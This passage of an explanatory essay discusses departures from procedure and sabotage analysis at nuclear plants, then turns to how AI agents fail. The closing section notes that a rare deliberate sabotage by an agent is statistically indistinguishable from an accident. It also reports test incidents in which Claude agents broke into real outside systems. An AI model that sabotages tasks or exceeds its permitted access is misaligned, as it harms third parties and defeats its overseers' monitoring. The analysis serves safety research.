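Departing from a procedure, a rule or an order sometimes protects a plant, although some departures, such as bypassing an interlock to save time, add danger. It is fairer to judge people by what they knew when they acted than by the outcome, which also depends on luck. At Davis-Besse in 1985, a crew delayed a cooling step that their procedure called for, and the plant recovered. At Fukushima in 2011, a plant manager defied an order for good reasons, but his defiance may have made little difference.

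### Davis-Besse, 9 June 1985

The accident at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, began at 01:35, when one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985). A false signal then closed the valves that supplied steam to the other main pump, and its flow died away over the next few minutes.

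The two auxiliary pumps were due to start automatically once the water in the steam generators fell low enough. An operator had learned to start by hand any safety system that was about to start by itself, so he got permission to start the pumps, but he pressed the wrong two buttons on the back panel. Those buttons signalled a broken steam line at both steam generators, and the control system, as designed, cut both off from auxiliary feedwater.

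The operator had almost nothing to gain by acting early. According to the NRC's log, one channel of the automatic system started four seconds before he pressed the buttons, and the other started five seconds after. The shift supervisor corrected the error in about a minute, which would have been enough if the equipment had worked. But both auxiliary pumps had shut themselves down because their turbines ran too fast, and the two closed valves wouldn't reopen from the control room.

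The crew then tried several things at once:

- Two operators went to the closed valves and opened them by hand.
- Two others ran to the auxiliary pumps, against the company's rule on running. Neither had ever restarted one, and both were stuck until a more experienced colleague arrived with a valve wrench.
- The assistant shift supervisor had been reading the emergency procedure aloud. He left it open on the desk and eventually went to connect a small electric pump normally used for startup. The plant had isolated this pump in January, because a break in its piping could have damaged the rooms that housed the auxiliary pumps. He had to open four valves and fit fuses, which took him about 4 minutes. Colleagues who had walked through the job needed 15 to 20.

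The startup pump delivered water at about 01:51, and the auxiliary pumps followed at 01:53 and 01:55. By then the steam generators had essentially boiled dry.

The procedure had called instead for feed and bleed, the last-resort cooling method that Dougherty later used as his example. It required the crew to start feed and bleed once both steam generators were "dry", which it defined by pressure and water level. According to the log, they reached that condition at 01:48:51. The shift supervisor was still waiting when the startup pump began to deliver water 2 minutes and 39 seconds later.

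He apparently didn't know that he was departing from the procedure. One criterion was a level of 8 inches, on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250, and the display that should have shown the trends was out of service. He told the NRC that he wanted to wait until the procedures required the step. But he also knew that the clean-up would keep the plant shut for days. Another operator had recommended the step twice, and the operations superintendent had told him by phone to prepare for it if no auxiliary pump was working within a minute.

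| Action | Relation to rules and plans | Judged on what the crew knew |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the auxiliary system by hand | Trained practice, with permission | Reasonable in principle, but for a gain of seconds |
| Running to the pump rooms | Broke a company rule | Right, because minutes mattered |
| Reconnecting the startup pump | Undid a precaution | Right, because no pipe had broken and the reactor was losing its cooling |
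| Waiting to start feed and bleed | Contrary to the procedure, probably without knowing it | Doubtful, and it turned out well |

The short wait was riskier than the crew thought. Operators and managers believed they had 30 minutes before they had to act. The NRC extrapolated that the reactor water would have reached 623°F (328°C) after about 20 minutes. At that temperature, water in the core would boil if the pressure fell to about 1,830 pounds per square inch, and the high-pressure injection pumps could push water in only below that pressure. In the manufacturer's calculations of a somewhat harsher accident, with cooling begun at 30 minutes, every case that succeeded also had the startup pump running. The wait was therefore safe largely because a colleague was connecting that pump. The NRC remained concerned about how well feed and bleed would work at this plant, and the Idaho National Engineering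 Laboratory's *Davis-Besse uncertainty study* examined the calculations.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 12 March 2011

The day after an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, fresh water for Unit 1 was running out. Around noon the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to inject seawater with a fire engine, and the president of TEPCO, the plant's operator, approved, according to the company's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011). Seawater can leave a reactor permanently unusable. In *The Decision to Inject Seawater* (2011), TEPCO denied that it had hesitated for this reason and argued that without fresh water it had no other choice.

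Injection began shortly after 19:00. About 20 minutes later a TEPCO executive stationed at the Prime Minister's Office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the government had not yet approved it. Headquarters agreed to suspend the injection. The government's investigation committee found in its interim report of December 2011 that Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give. He then gave the order loudly enough for headquarters to hear over the video link. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) gave the same account, citing government and company sources, and reported that some people criticised him while others credited him with keeping the crisis from getting worse.

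Yoshida was right to keep the water flowing, given what he knew. Headquarters was waiting for permission and had no information about the reactor to indicate that stopping would be safer. The improvised supply might also have been hard to restart.

The benefit was probably smaller than his admirers thought. TEPCO's analysis in May 2011 indicated that most of the fuel in Unit 1 had melted by that morning, about 12 hours before the argument about seawater. The company later found that some of the water from the fire engines had flowed into other pipes instead of the reactor. He knew neither fact at the time, so neither makes his decision worse.

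The concealment is harder to defend. TEPCO told the public that injection had stopped for 55 minutes and corrected this only in late May. Anyone at headquarters estimating the reactor's state that night had a false figure for the water going in. Yoshida may have feared that an open refusal would bring a more direct order, or his removal. NAIIC (2012), the Japanese parliament's independent commission, criticised the Prime Minister's Office for interventions that confused the line of command, which gives that fear some support.

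### What the American rule permits

An American operator in a similar position could rely on a written permission, 10 CFR 50.54(x). The NRC proposed it in 1982 because its regulations allowed no departure from a licence, including the technical specifications, which set detailed operating limits and required actions. At Three Mile Island, the crew had needed to isolate tanks of water pressurised with nitrogen while the reactor's pressure was still high, to keep the gas out of the core. The technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need.

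The permission, which the NRC adopted in 1983, has several conditions:

- There is an emergency, and the action is reasonable.
- The public's health and safety need the action immediately.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
- A licensed senior operator, at least, approves it beforehand.

The plant must also notify the NRC before acting if there is time, and otherwise as soon as possible. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification* later clarified that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure.

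The commissioners had considered requiring agreement from NRC staff as well. They decided against it because it would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and NRC staff on site might not be qualified to judge. The NRC reviews each departure afterwards, and said it would take enforcement action only if the departure was unreasonable given all the relevant circumstances. The commissioners admitted that the proposal gave plants no significant guidance on when it applied, and no standards for that later review.

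The permission is narrow and does not cover a plant that merely wants to avoid an unnecessary shutdown. That plant has to ask the NRC to temporarily not enforce a requirement, under *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. A separate paragraph in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) covers national security emergencies. The NRC has kept the same wording for plants licensed under its newer Part 53 (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*, as of July 2026). At some of those plants, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may give the approval instead of a senior operator.

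The permission would not have covered the wait at Davis-Besse, because feed and bleed was available and the procedure called for it. It also applies to licences, so it would not have settled Yoshida's dispute with his headquarters. But its test is a good one for both cases, because it depends on what was apparent at the time rather than on the outcome. The duty to report would have ruled out Yoshida's concealment, though not his decision.

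### The resilience engineering critique

A group of safety researchers thinks regulators have the relationship between procedures and safety largely backwards. Their field, resilience engineering, developed in the early 2000s around Erik Hollnagel, who had created CREAM; David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems; and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot. They define resilience roughly as the ability to adjust to disturbances and keep working.

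Arguments for departing from a procedure start from the premise that no procedure covers every situation. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail*, contrasts two views. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. In the second, a procedure is a resource, and safety comes from skill in judging when and how to adapt it. People can therefore fail by adapting badly or by not adapting at all. The NRC's investigators had similarly concluded about Davis-Besse that detailed step-by-step instructions were impractical for events the plant's designers had not planned for.

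Hollnagel also distinguishes work as imagined by managers and designers from work as done. At Davis-Besse, the work went worse than imagined in one case and better in another. According to the plant's training records, its equipment operators could restart an auxiliary pump, but two of them could not. Practice walks suggested that connecting the startup pump would take at least 15 minutes, but it took 4.

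The third claim is that the same habits produce both success and failure. Starting a safety system early usually helps, and one Davis-Besse operator compared it to preventive medicine. The man who pressed the wrong buttons was doing what his colleagues did, for the same reason. Hollnagel (2014), in *Safety-I and Safety-II*, concludes that safety staff should study ordinary successful work as well as accidents. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, they can learn from the other 9,999. He uses "Safety-I" for the usual aim of minimizing failures and "Safety-II" for the aim of maximizing successes.

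In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2010) treat "error" as a judgement that people make after they know the outcome, and Dekker applies the same reasoning to "violation". The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in a set of cases, using versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that were "appropriate" was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The withdrawn accusations against the Chernobyl staff suggest that knowing the outcome also affects accident investigators' judgements.

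Hindsight can also make the critics' own examples look stronger than they are. Dekker has used the example of Swissair Flight 111, whose crew found smoke in the cockpit in 1998 and worked through their checklists while preparing to dump fuel. The aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing everyone aboard. Canadian investigators calculated that the fire would have prevented a safe landing even if the crew had headed straight for the nearest suitable airport, so the crash is not as clear an example of a failure to adapt as it looks.

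### Where the critique is weaker

A record of success can hide a growing risk. Suppose a short cut raises the chance of an accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 each time. A crew that uses it 100 times still has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident, so the short cut will seem safe from their experience. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described something similar at NASA and called it the normalisation of deviance.

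Davis-Besse had the same problem with its equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), an American campaign group, noted that a new instrument had caused two false signals before the one that closed the steam valves in June, and that the plant had tolerated them. The NRC's *Precursor Description and Analysis* records that an auxiliary pump had failed in January, during a loss of feedwater, when its water supply switched over. The same kind of switch happened in June. Staff who judged the January event only by how well the plant had coped would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

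The claim that success and failure have the same causes also needs qualifying. If the same habit leads to both, it can't explain the difference, so an analyst has to look for what made the situation different. At Davis-Besse, the difference was five identical pairs of buttons at knee height, with unclear labels. Toledo Edison, which ran the plant, had told the NRC in January that the buttons needed redesigning. ATHEANA's developers would have looked for the same thing, so the two schools differ less on this point than their vocabulary suggests.

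Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who had co-edited the first major book on resilience engineering, argued in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I is a caricature. Engineers in fields such as aviation and defence have long designed hazards out in advance, instead of merely counting failures. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Dominic Cooper (2022) objected that Safety-II's advocates had produced hardly any evidence that it makes workplaces safer. His criticism seems fair. There is good evidence that people adapt procedures and have to. The Halden crews, for example, could not identify a broken tube once the usual readings were missing. Evidence that an organisation has fewer accidents after adopting Safety-II is much harder to find, and for rare accidents it would take a very long time to collect.

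Regulators also need a word for knowingly breaking a rule, since they can't supervise every shift and have to tell people in advance what is unacceptable. The hindsight problem is a reason to apply the word carefully, as in 50.54(x), where the test is what was apparent at the time. Without the word, regulators would find it harder to deal with a technician who bypasses an interlock to finish early and would hide it if asked.

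### What a risk assessment can do with this

A PRA includes helpful human action mainly as recovery. In broad terms, the American PRA standard allows credit for a recovery action if there are cues to prompt it, there are enough people to do it, and the crew has a procedure and training for it or the analyst can justify the lack of them. The analyst then assigns the action a probability of failure, as for any other action.

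After Davis-Besse, NRC staff had to choose such probabilities, as they describe in the NRC's *Issue 122*. To estimate the chance that a crew would fail to restart a tripped auxiliary pump in time, they used

P(T > t) = (1 + λt) × e^(−λt)

Here T is the time the job takes, t is the 23.4 minutes available, and λ is 0.22 per minute, so the job's most likely time is about 4.5 minutes. The result is 3.6%, and they added 1% for the chance that the crew could not reach the pump.

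The 4.5 minutes is how long the two Davis-Besse operators took to reset the turbines, which did not get the pumps to work. On average, water flowed about 12.4 minutes after the pumps tripped. With that as the most likely time, the same formula gives about 44%. The staff dealt with this gap separately by assuming that 76% of events would fall on evenings, nights or weekends, that half of these would leave the job to an inexperienced operator, and that 90% of those operators would fail, which adds 34%. They described these assumptions as arbitrary.

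The staff also used judgement alone to raise the probability that a crew would fail to use feed and bleed from 0.015 to 0.10, because of the reluctance to use it at Davis-Besse. For a plant with two auxiliary feedwater trains, this raised the calculated frequency of core melt by 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about one core melt per 12,000 reactor-years. The staff closed the question in 1989 without new requirements because plants had already improved their procedures.

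Unplanned success is much harder to include. An analyst can't assign a probability or an event tree branch to a rescue that nobody has thought of. EDF's analysts add a residual probability for failures they could not imagine, but there is no such allowance for unimagined successes. Hollnagel's own method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), maps how everyday variations in work combine, but it doesn't produce probabilities that an analyst could use in a PRA.

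Leaving out improvised rescues makes the calculated risk too high, but usually by a limited factor. If improvisation would save the core in a fraction *r* of the accidents that the model counts as core damage, the true frequency is (1 − *r*) times the calculated one. Crews who succeeded half the time would halve the frequency, and they would have to succeed nine times in ten to reduce it tenfold. Leaving out an error of commission makes the calculated risk too low, and by a factor that has no such limit. In the invented leak example at the start, the error added a path a hundred times as frequent as the one already counted. Improvisation can also go wrong, as when the staff at Biblis opened a test pipe to free a stuck valve. An analyst therefore can't assume that the omitted rescues cancel out the omitted errors.

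A plant can turn some improvisations into planned actions. In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and they bought portable pumps and generators and wrote instructions for using them. Analysts can now estimate how often a crew would fail to connect a portable pump in time, although the time measured in a practice walk may be a poor guide, as with the auxiliary pumps at Davis-Besse.

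## How are sabotage and other hostile acts analysed?

Nobody in the cases so far intended to damage a plant, even those who knowingly broke rules. Swain and Guttmann left hostile acts out of their handbook, and most PRA analysts leave them out too. Security specialists study these acts separately, usually without a failure rate. They describe an attacker, assume the attacker tries to cause a release of radioactive material, and assess whether the plant's defences would hold.

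### Why security analysts drop the failure rate

In principle, an analyst could treat sabotage like any other cause of an accident:

frequency of damage = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds

The main obstacle to analysing sabotage is estimating how often it will be attempted. Serious attempts to sabotage reactors are very rare, and they depend on motives and opportunities that change from year to year. Security analysts therefore assume that an attempt happens and study only whether it would succeed. They also look for the most damaging attempt an attacker could make, because an attacker has no reason to choose a less damaging one.

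The NRC defended this position in court in the 1980s, when a citizens' group wanted it to consider sabotage in the environmental review of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the court accepted the agency's view that existing risk assessment techniques gave no meaningful basis for measuring the risk of sabotage.

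Engineers have tried to combine the analysis of accidents and sabotage. *Measures of safeguards risk employing PRA (MOSREP)* describes a method for judging whether design changes, damage control and physical protection are worthwhile defences against sabotage. An NRC study judged such changes by how much they would reduce the frequency of core melt from accidents and sabotage together. Its analysts could not use the official description of the attacker, because it contained no frequencies, and they found simulations of the plant's physical protection too expensive.

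A sabotage analysis that drops the failure rate gives only the probability that an attempt would succeed, which can't be added to a core damage frequency. The NRC's safety goals for reactors also exclude sabotage. A plant owner choosing between a better pump and a better fence can therefore estimate the reduction in risk only for the pump.

### The design basis threat

The design basis threat is the official description of the attacker. The NRC has had one in its regulations since 1979 and requires plants to defend against it with "high assurance". The current version, in *Purpose and scope*, section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers a violent assault from outside, possibly with inside help, as well as an internal threat, vehicle bombs and a cyberattack. The public text is general, and the NRC keeps the details confidential.

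The IAEA recommends that governments write a design basis threat in five steps:

1. Go through the national assessment of threats and pick out adversaries who could and might cause a serious release.
2. Group them into types and describe each type's capabilities.
3. Adjust the descriptions for policy reasons, such as caution or cost.
4. Adapt them to the particular plant.
5. Consult the other authorities and settle the final version.

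Analysts shouldn't drop an adversary from the list on the grounds that the plant's existing security would defeat them. The plant might later remove that security because nothing in the design basis threat requires it. Analysts should also hesitate to drop a capable group that seems to lack a motive. But they shouldn't combine the worst features of every group into one attacker who couldn't exist.

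The third step makes the result partly a political decision. Caution tends to raise the assumed capabilities of the attacker, while cost tends to lower them. Above some level of capability, the government rather than the plant is mainly responsible for stopping the attack. The design basis threat therefore defines what a plant must be able to resist and does not predict the attacks it will face. A plant that meets it may still be open to a stronger attacker.

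### From fault trees to vital areas

Once the attacker is defined, the next step is to decide which parts of the plant to protect. The standard guide was the IAEA's *Identification of Vital Areas at Nuclear Facilities* (2013), number 16 in its Nuclear Security Series. The agency replaced it with *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), which keeps the same basic method. A vital area is a part of the plant that needs special protection because sabotage there, alone or together with other acts, could lead to a serious release.

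The analysis begins by assuming that an attack succeeds and releases all the radioactive material in a given place. If that release would stay below the government's limit, the plant doesn't need vital areas for that material. Otherwise the team builds a logic model of the ways sabotage could cause a release. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Vital Area Identification* (2008), a plant's probabilistic risk assessment supplies much of the information and basic structure for this model. The team replaces the random failures in the fault trees with deliberate acts, removes acts beyond the attacker's abilities, and then replaces each remaining act with the room where someone could carry it out.

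An imaginary plant shows how this changes the priorities. When the plant loses outside power, its reactor needs one of two pumps. Pump 1 is in room A and pump 2 is in room B, and both depend on a control cabinet in room C. Outside power fails once in 20 years, each pump independently fails on 2% of demands, and the cabinet fails on one demand in 10,000.

| Way to lose both pumps | Frequency by accident | Rooms a saboteur must enter |
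|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year | A and B |
| The cabinet fails | 0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year | C |

The cabinet accounts for only a fifth of the accident risk, but a saboteur needs to reach just one room to disable it. The IAEA also tells analysts to assume that outside power is already lost, because a plant can't guard the whole grid. To block both routes, this plant must protect room C and either A or B. Protecting all three would also work, but more locked doors cost more and can slow staff in an emergency. The IAEA therefore lets plants choose among the sufficient sets by weighing cost, difficulty and effects on safe operation.

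The PRA model needs other changes too. Analysts leave out some events, such as several independent systems failing at once, because they are so unlikely to happen by chance, but one attacker might cause them. Level 1 PRAs for power reactors cover only damage to the core, so used fuel and waste need separate analysis.

Credit for recovery is another difficulty. Fault trees often contain assumptions, some unstated, about what operators will do. Under the IAEA's 2024 guidance, analysts should identify these assumptions and decide whether the staff could still act during an attack. They can take no credit for portable equipment until staff have installed and started it. This is much stricter than the treatment of accidents, and reasonably so, because attackers may still be on the site.

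The resulting list of vital areas contains no probabilities. In the words of the 2013 guide, "an area is either vital or it is not". This makes the list easy to apply, but it does not show differences between areas. Cohn, Sandt and colleagues, in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, point out that security analysts assume imminent core damage as soon as anyone sabotages a vital area. This is cautious but leaves out the time a crew might have to respond.

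### The Doel 4 turbine

Fences and guards do less to stop insiders, people with authorised access who use it to cause harm or help others do so. The best-known recent insider case at a nuclear plant, at Doel in Belgium, remains unsolved. AI safety researchers have also compared AI systems to insiders.

On 5 August 2014 the Doel 4 reactor shut down automatically after its steam turbine lost its lubricating oil. About 65,000 litres had drained away in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that staff couldn't stop the turbine in time to save it, but that the damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Belgium's nuclear regulator had concluded the leak was probably caused by a deliberate manual act.

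World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that the regulator suspected a worker of causing the shutdown. A spokesman for the operator, Electrabel, said that no outsiders had entered the plant, but would not say whether an employee was responsible. By the autumn investigators were focusing on terrorism, and the head of Belgium's threat analysis agency thought someone had planned the act for a long time. The investigation ended after seven years without establishing who did it or why.

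The repair cost €30 million and the reactor was out of service for four and a half months, according to AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014). Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) put the possible loss of income at €40 million a month. At that rate, lost income over the whole outage would have been about €180 million, six times the repair bill. The regulator also imposed stricter security on all Belgian nuclear plants, as The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reported.

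The reactor's safety systems worked, and in a PRA the event would look much like any other loss of the turbine. Vital area identification might well have missed it too, because that method ranks targets by the radiation they could release. An insider who wanted to hurt the company or the country's electricity supply had a reason to choose a target that neither analysis ranks highly.

The case also shows that a historical rate would be of little use for estimating the risk of sabotage. Belgium's seven reactors had run for roughly 240 reactor-years by then, so one such act gives a rate of about 0.004 per reactor-year. But the risk at Doel over the following year depended mainly on whether the culprit still worked there and still wanted to cause damage, so it could have been far higher than 0.004 or close to zero.

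### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Governments that protect many sites at once, from ports to power stations, can't avoid comparing them. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula that looks much like the one for accidents:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* noted that probabilities based on past events are of limited use against groups that keep inventing new kinds of attack. The department's analysts relied heavily on expert judgement instead.

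The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that better estimates would not be enough, because the formula itself can give misleading results. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examined RAMCAP, a version of the method, and then the formula in general. One of his objections is that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms.

Suppose a warehouse has guards on half of all nights, and an attack succeeds only when they are away. The threat, or probability that someone attacks it in a given year, is 0.5. The average vulnerability is also 0.5, so the formula, which multiplies the two, gives a 0.25 probability of a successful attack. But an attacker who watches the guards will come on an unguarded night, and the probability is then 0.5. For a second warehouse with a threat of 0.6 and a constant vulnerability of 0.6, the formula gives 0.36. It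 therefore ranks the second warehouse as the greater risk, although a successful attack is more likely at the first.

Cox also objected that the formula can't show the best way to divide a security budget, because protecting one site changes the threat to the others.

### Two targets

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An attacker can strike one of two equally valuable targets. An attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on the weak target and 0.1 on the strong one. The defender can make only one improvement, which is to reduce the probability from 0.1 to 0 on the strong target or from 0.9 to 0.8 on the weak one.

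| Defence | Attacker picks at random | Attacker picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perfect the strong target | (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Improve the weak target | (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45 | 0.8 |

Perfecting the strong target achieves nothing against an attacker who can choose the weaker one, but an analyst who treats the choice of target as random would rate the two improvements equally.

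Real attackers are probably in between, since they may not know which target is weaker. If an attacker knows the weaker target half the time and otherwise picks at random, the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Perfecting the strong target lowers this probability only to 0.675, while improving the weak one lowers it to 0.625.

An expert could easily improve on the assumption that the attacker chooses a target at random. If intelligence analysts correctly judge that the attacker will choose the weak target with a probability of 0.95, the overall probability of a successful attack is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the defender then uses a larger budget to protect the weak target completely, and the analysts leave their threat estimates unchanged, they will calculate a risk of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But the added protection makes those estimates wrong, because the attacker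 will switch to the other target and succeed with a probability of 0.1, which is 20 times higher.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

This problem led to a public argument over the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment. The 2006 assessment used PRA methods to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices as if they were chance events in an event tree. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, advised against using the assessment in its existing form. It recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own objectives.

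In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach, arguing that the field was new, that no single method was likely to meet every need, and that PRA was still useful. Their best argument is that a defender who doesn't know what an attacker will do can express that uncertainty as a probability without implying that the attacker chooses at random. Event trees also require analysts to set out each stage of an attack, and many of those stages, such as the spread of a disease, are matters of chance.

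Gerald Brown, an operations researcher, and Cox replied in 2011 that applying conventional PRA to terrorism could lead to recommendations that increase the risk of attack. They had three main points:

- Attackers may base their choices on what they know of the defender's risk estimates, so an estimate can change the behaviour it describes.
- Experts have a poor record of predicting political events and conflicts.
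- One small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim that the formula is a sound guide to spending, however unrealistic the example looks.

The last point is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. On the main issue, the two sides disagree less than it seemed. An analyst can repair the two-target calculation by asking the experts for new threat estimates for each possible defence. If the weak target were perfectly protected, they would say that the attacker will choose the other one, and the sum would be 0.1.

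The repair soon becomes impractical. With 20 possible security measures, each either adopted or not, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. No panel of experts could give estimates for all of them, so the analysts need a rule for how the attacker will respond, and that rule is a model of an intelligent adversary. Brown and Cox's argument is therefore stronger where the results will guide spending on defences. Ezell and colleagues' approach is more defensible for estimating the harm an attack would do once it has begun.

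### Letting the attacker respond

The main alternative comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Cox favoured a model with two levels, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the least bad outcome. If the harm is the same everywhere, this means choosing *d* to reach

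min over *d* of [ max over *t* of P(success | *t*, *d*) ]

where *d* is a defence the defender can afford and *t* is a target. In the two-target table, the larger figure is 0.9 if the defender perfects the strong target and 0.8 if the defender improves the weak one, so the defender improves the weak one. The calculation needs no estimate of how likely each target is to be attacked.

Game theory can also show when a defender should be unpredictable. Suppose two equally valuable buildings share one team of guards, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.2 if the guards are there and 0.8 if they aren't. If the guards always watch the building that analysts consider the more likely target, an attacker who notices will choose the other and succeed with probability 0.8. If the guards pick a building at random each night and keep the choice secret, the probability falls to 0.5 whichever building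 the attacker chooses.

These models also make the strong assumptions that the defender knows what the attacker wants and can see, and that the attacker chooses sensibly. A model that assumed the Doel attacker cared only about radiation would have predicted the wrong target, because the attacker chose the turbine.

In 2007, Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson modelled an attacker who can see the defences and a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker values. In their model, strengthening one location makes attacks elsewhere more likely, and the best plan sometimes leaves a location undefended. A defender who feared every possible attacker equally would get a different plan, so the best plan depends on a judgement about the attacker's motives.

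The design basis threat avoids that judgement within the plant, because guards must protect every vital area whichever one the attacker prefers. This is possible because a plant has a limited number of vital areas. A government with thousands of bridges, ports and power stations can't protect them all to the same standard, so it has to decide which attackers and targets to worry about most.

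## Do AI systems fail at random, by misreading a situation or in pursuit of a goal?

Reliability analysts treat pump failures as chance events, while security analysts assume an insider may choose the worst moment to act. Neither approach obviously fits the AI agents that companies now give work to. These agents are AI models that use tools, for example to run commands on a computer or fill in forms on websites.

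Investigators can rerun an AI agent from the same point as often as they like with one detail changed, which was impossible with the crew at Three Mile Island. These reruns help because the three main explanations of a failure predict different results.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Random failure, a chance event with a stable probability | Nothing in particular, but another run of the same task may go right |
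| Misreading of the situation | Correcting the false information |
| Goal-directed deviation, a departure from what was asked that serves an aim the system is pursuing | Changing what the act would gain, or the opportunity for it |

One incident can involve all three.

### Random failure and the "hot mess"

The best evidence for random failure comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran the same models on the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

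error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, and runs from 0 (the same error every time) to 1 (pure scatter).

Suppose three agents each have to set a flow of water to 100 litres a second, and the error is the square of the distance from 100.

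| Agent's settings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 84 half the time, 96 half the time | 90 | 100 | 36 | 0.26 |

Averaging four attempts by the second agent would cut its variance to 25, but averaging the first agent's attempts would not reduce its error, because it makes the same error every time.

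Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting they measured. They also split the attempts at each question at the median length, since part of the rise could come from models reasoning longer on harder questions. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This comparison is more convincing because the question is the same.

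Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but more scattered errors on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy. In an artificial test, models of different sizes learned to copy a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. But they trained these models to imitate single steps, so small errors would naturally build up over a long sequence.

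They conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are three reasons to be careful with that conclusion.

The first is arithmetic. Take a single test that an agent either passes (1) or fails (0), and suppose it fails in a share *q* of runs. Its average is 1 − *q*, so

bias² = *q*², variance = *q*(1 − *q*), and error-incoherence = 1 − *q*

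An agent that fails one run in 20 by accident scores 0.95, and so does an agent that sabotages one run in 20 on purpose. The split describes the pattern of the errors, not their cause, so a rare deliberate act looks the same as a rare accident.

The choice of tasks matters too. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, where they think the training objective matched what the developers wanted. They worry that where the two don't match, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve and other errors shrink.

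Finally, even their longest tasks were short by the standards of late 2026. In one of Anthropic's incidents, described below, an agent took 1,881 actions, most of them to carry out one plan. A single selected case can't overturn a trend, but it shows that an agent can stay coherent over a long run.

The closest human category for scattered errors is the slip, in which a person has the right intention but carries it out wrongly. The measurements cover only results, though, and a model whose answer changes on every attempt might have had no stable intention at all, so "random failure" is the safer term.

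### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

The most thoroughly studied cases of possible misreading are four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models, which the company assessed in a paper published in September 2026. All four happened in hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected, and over seven runs the models got into real systems belonging to outsiders.

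In July, Anthropic first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had studied all three in depth and found them rather different from one another. It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

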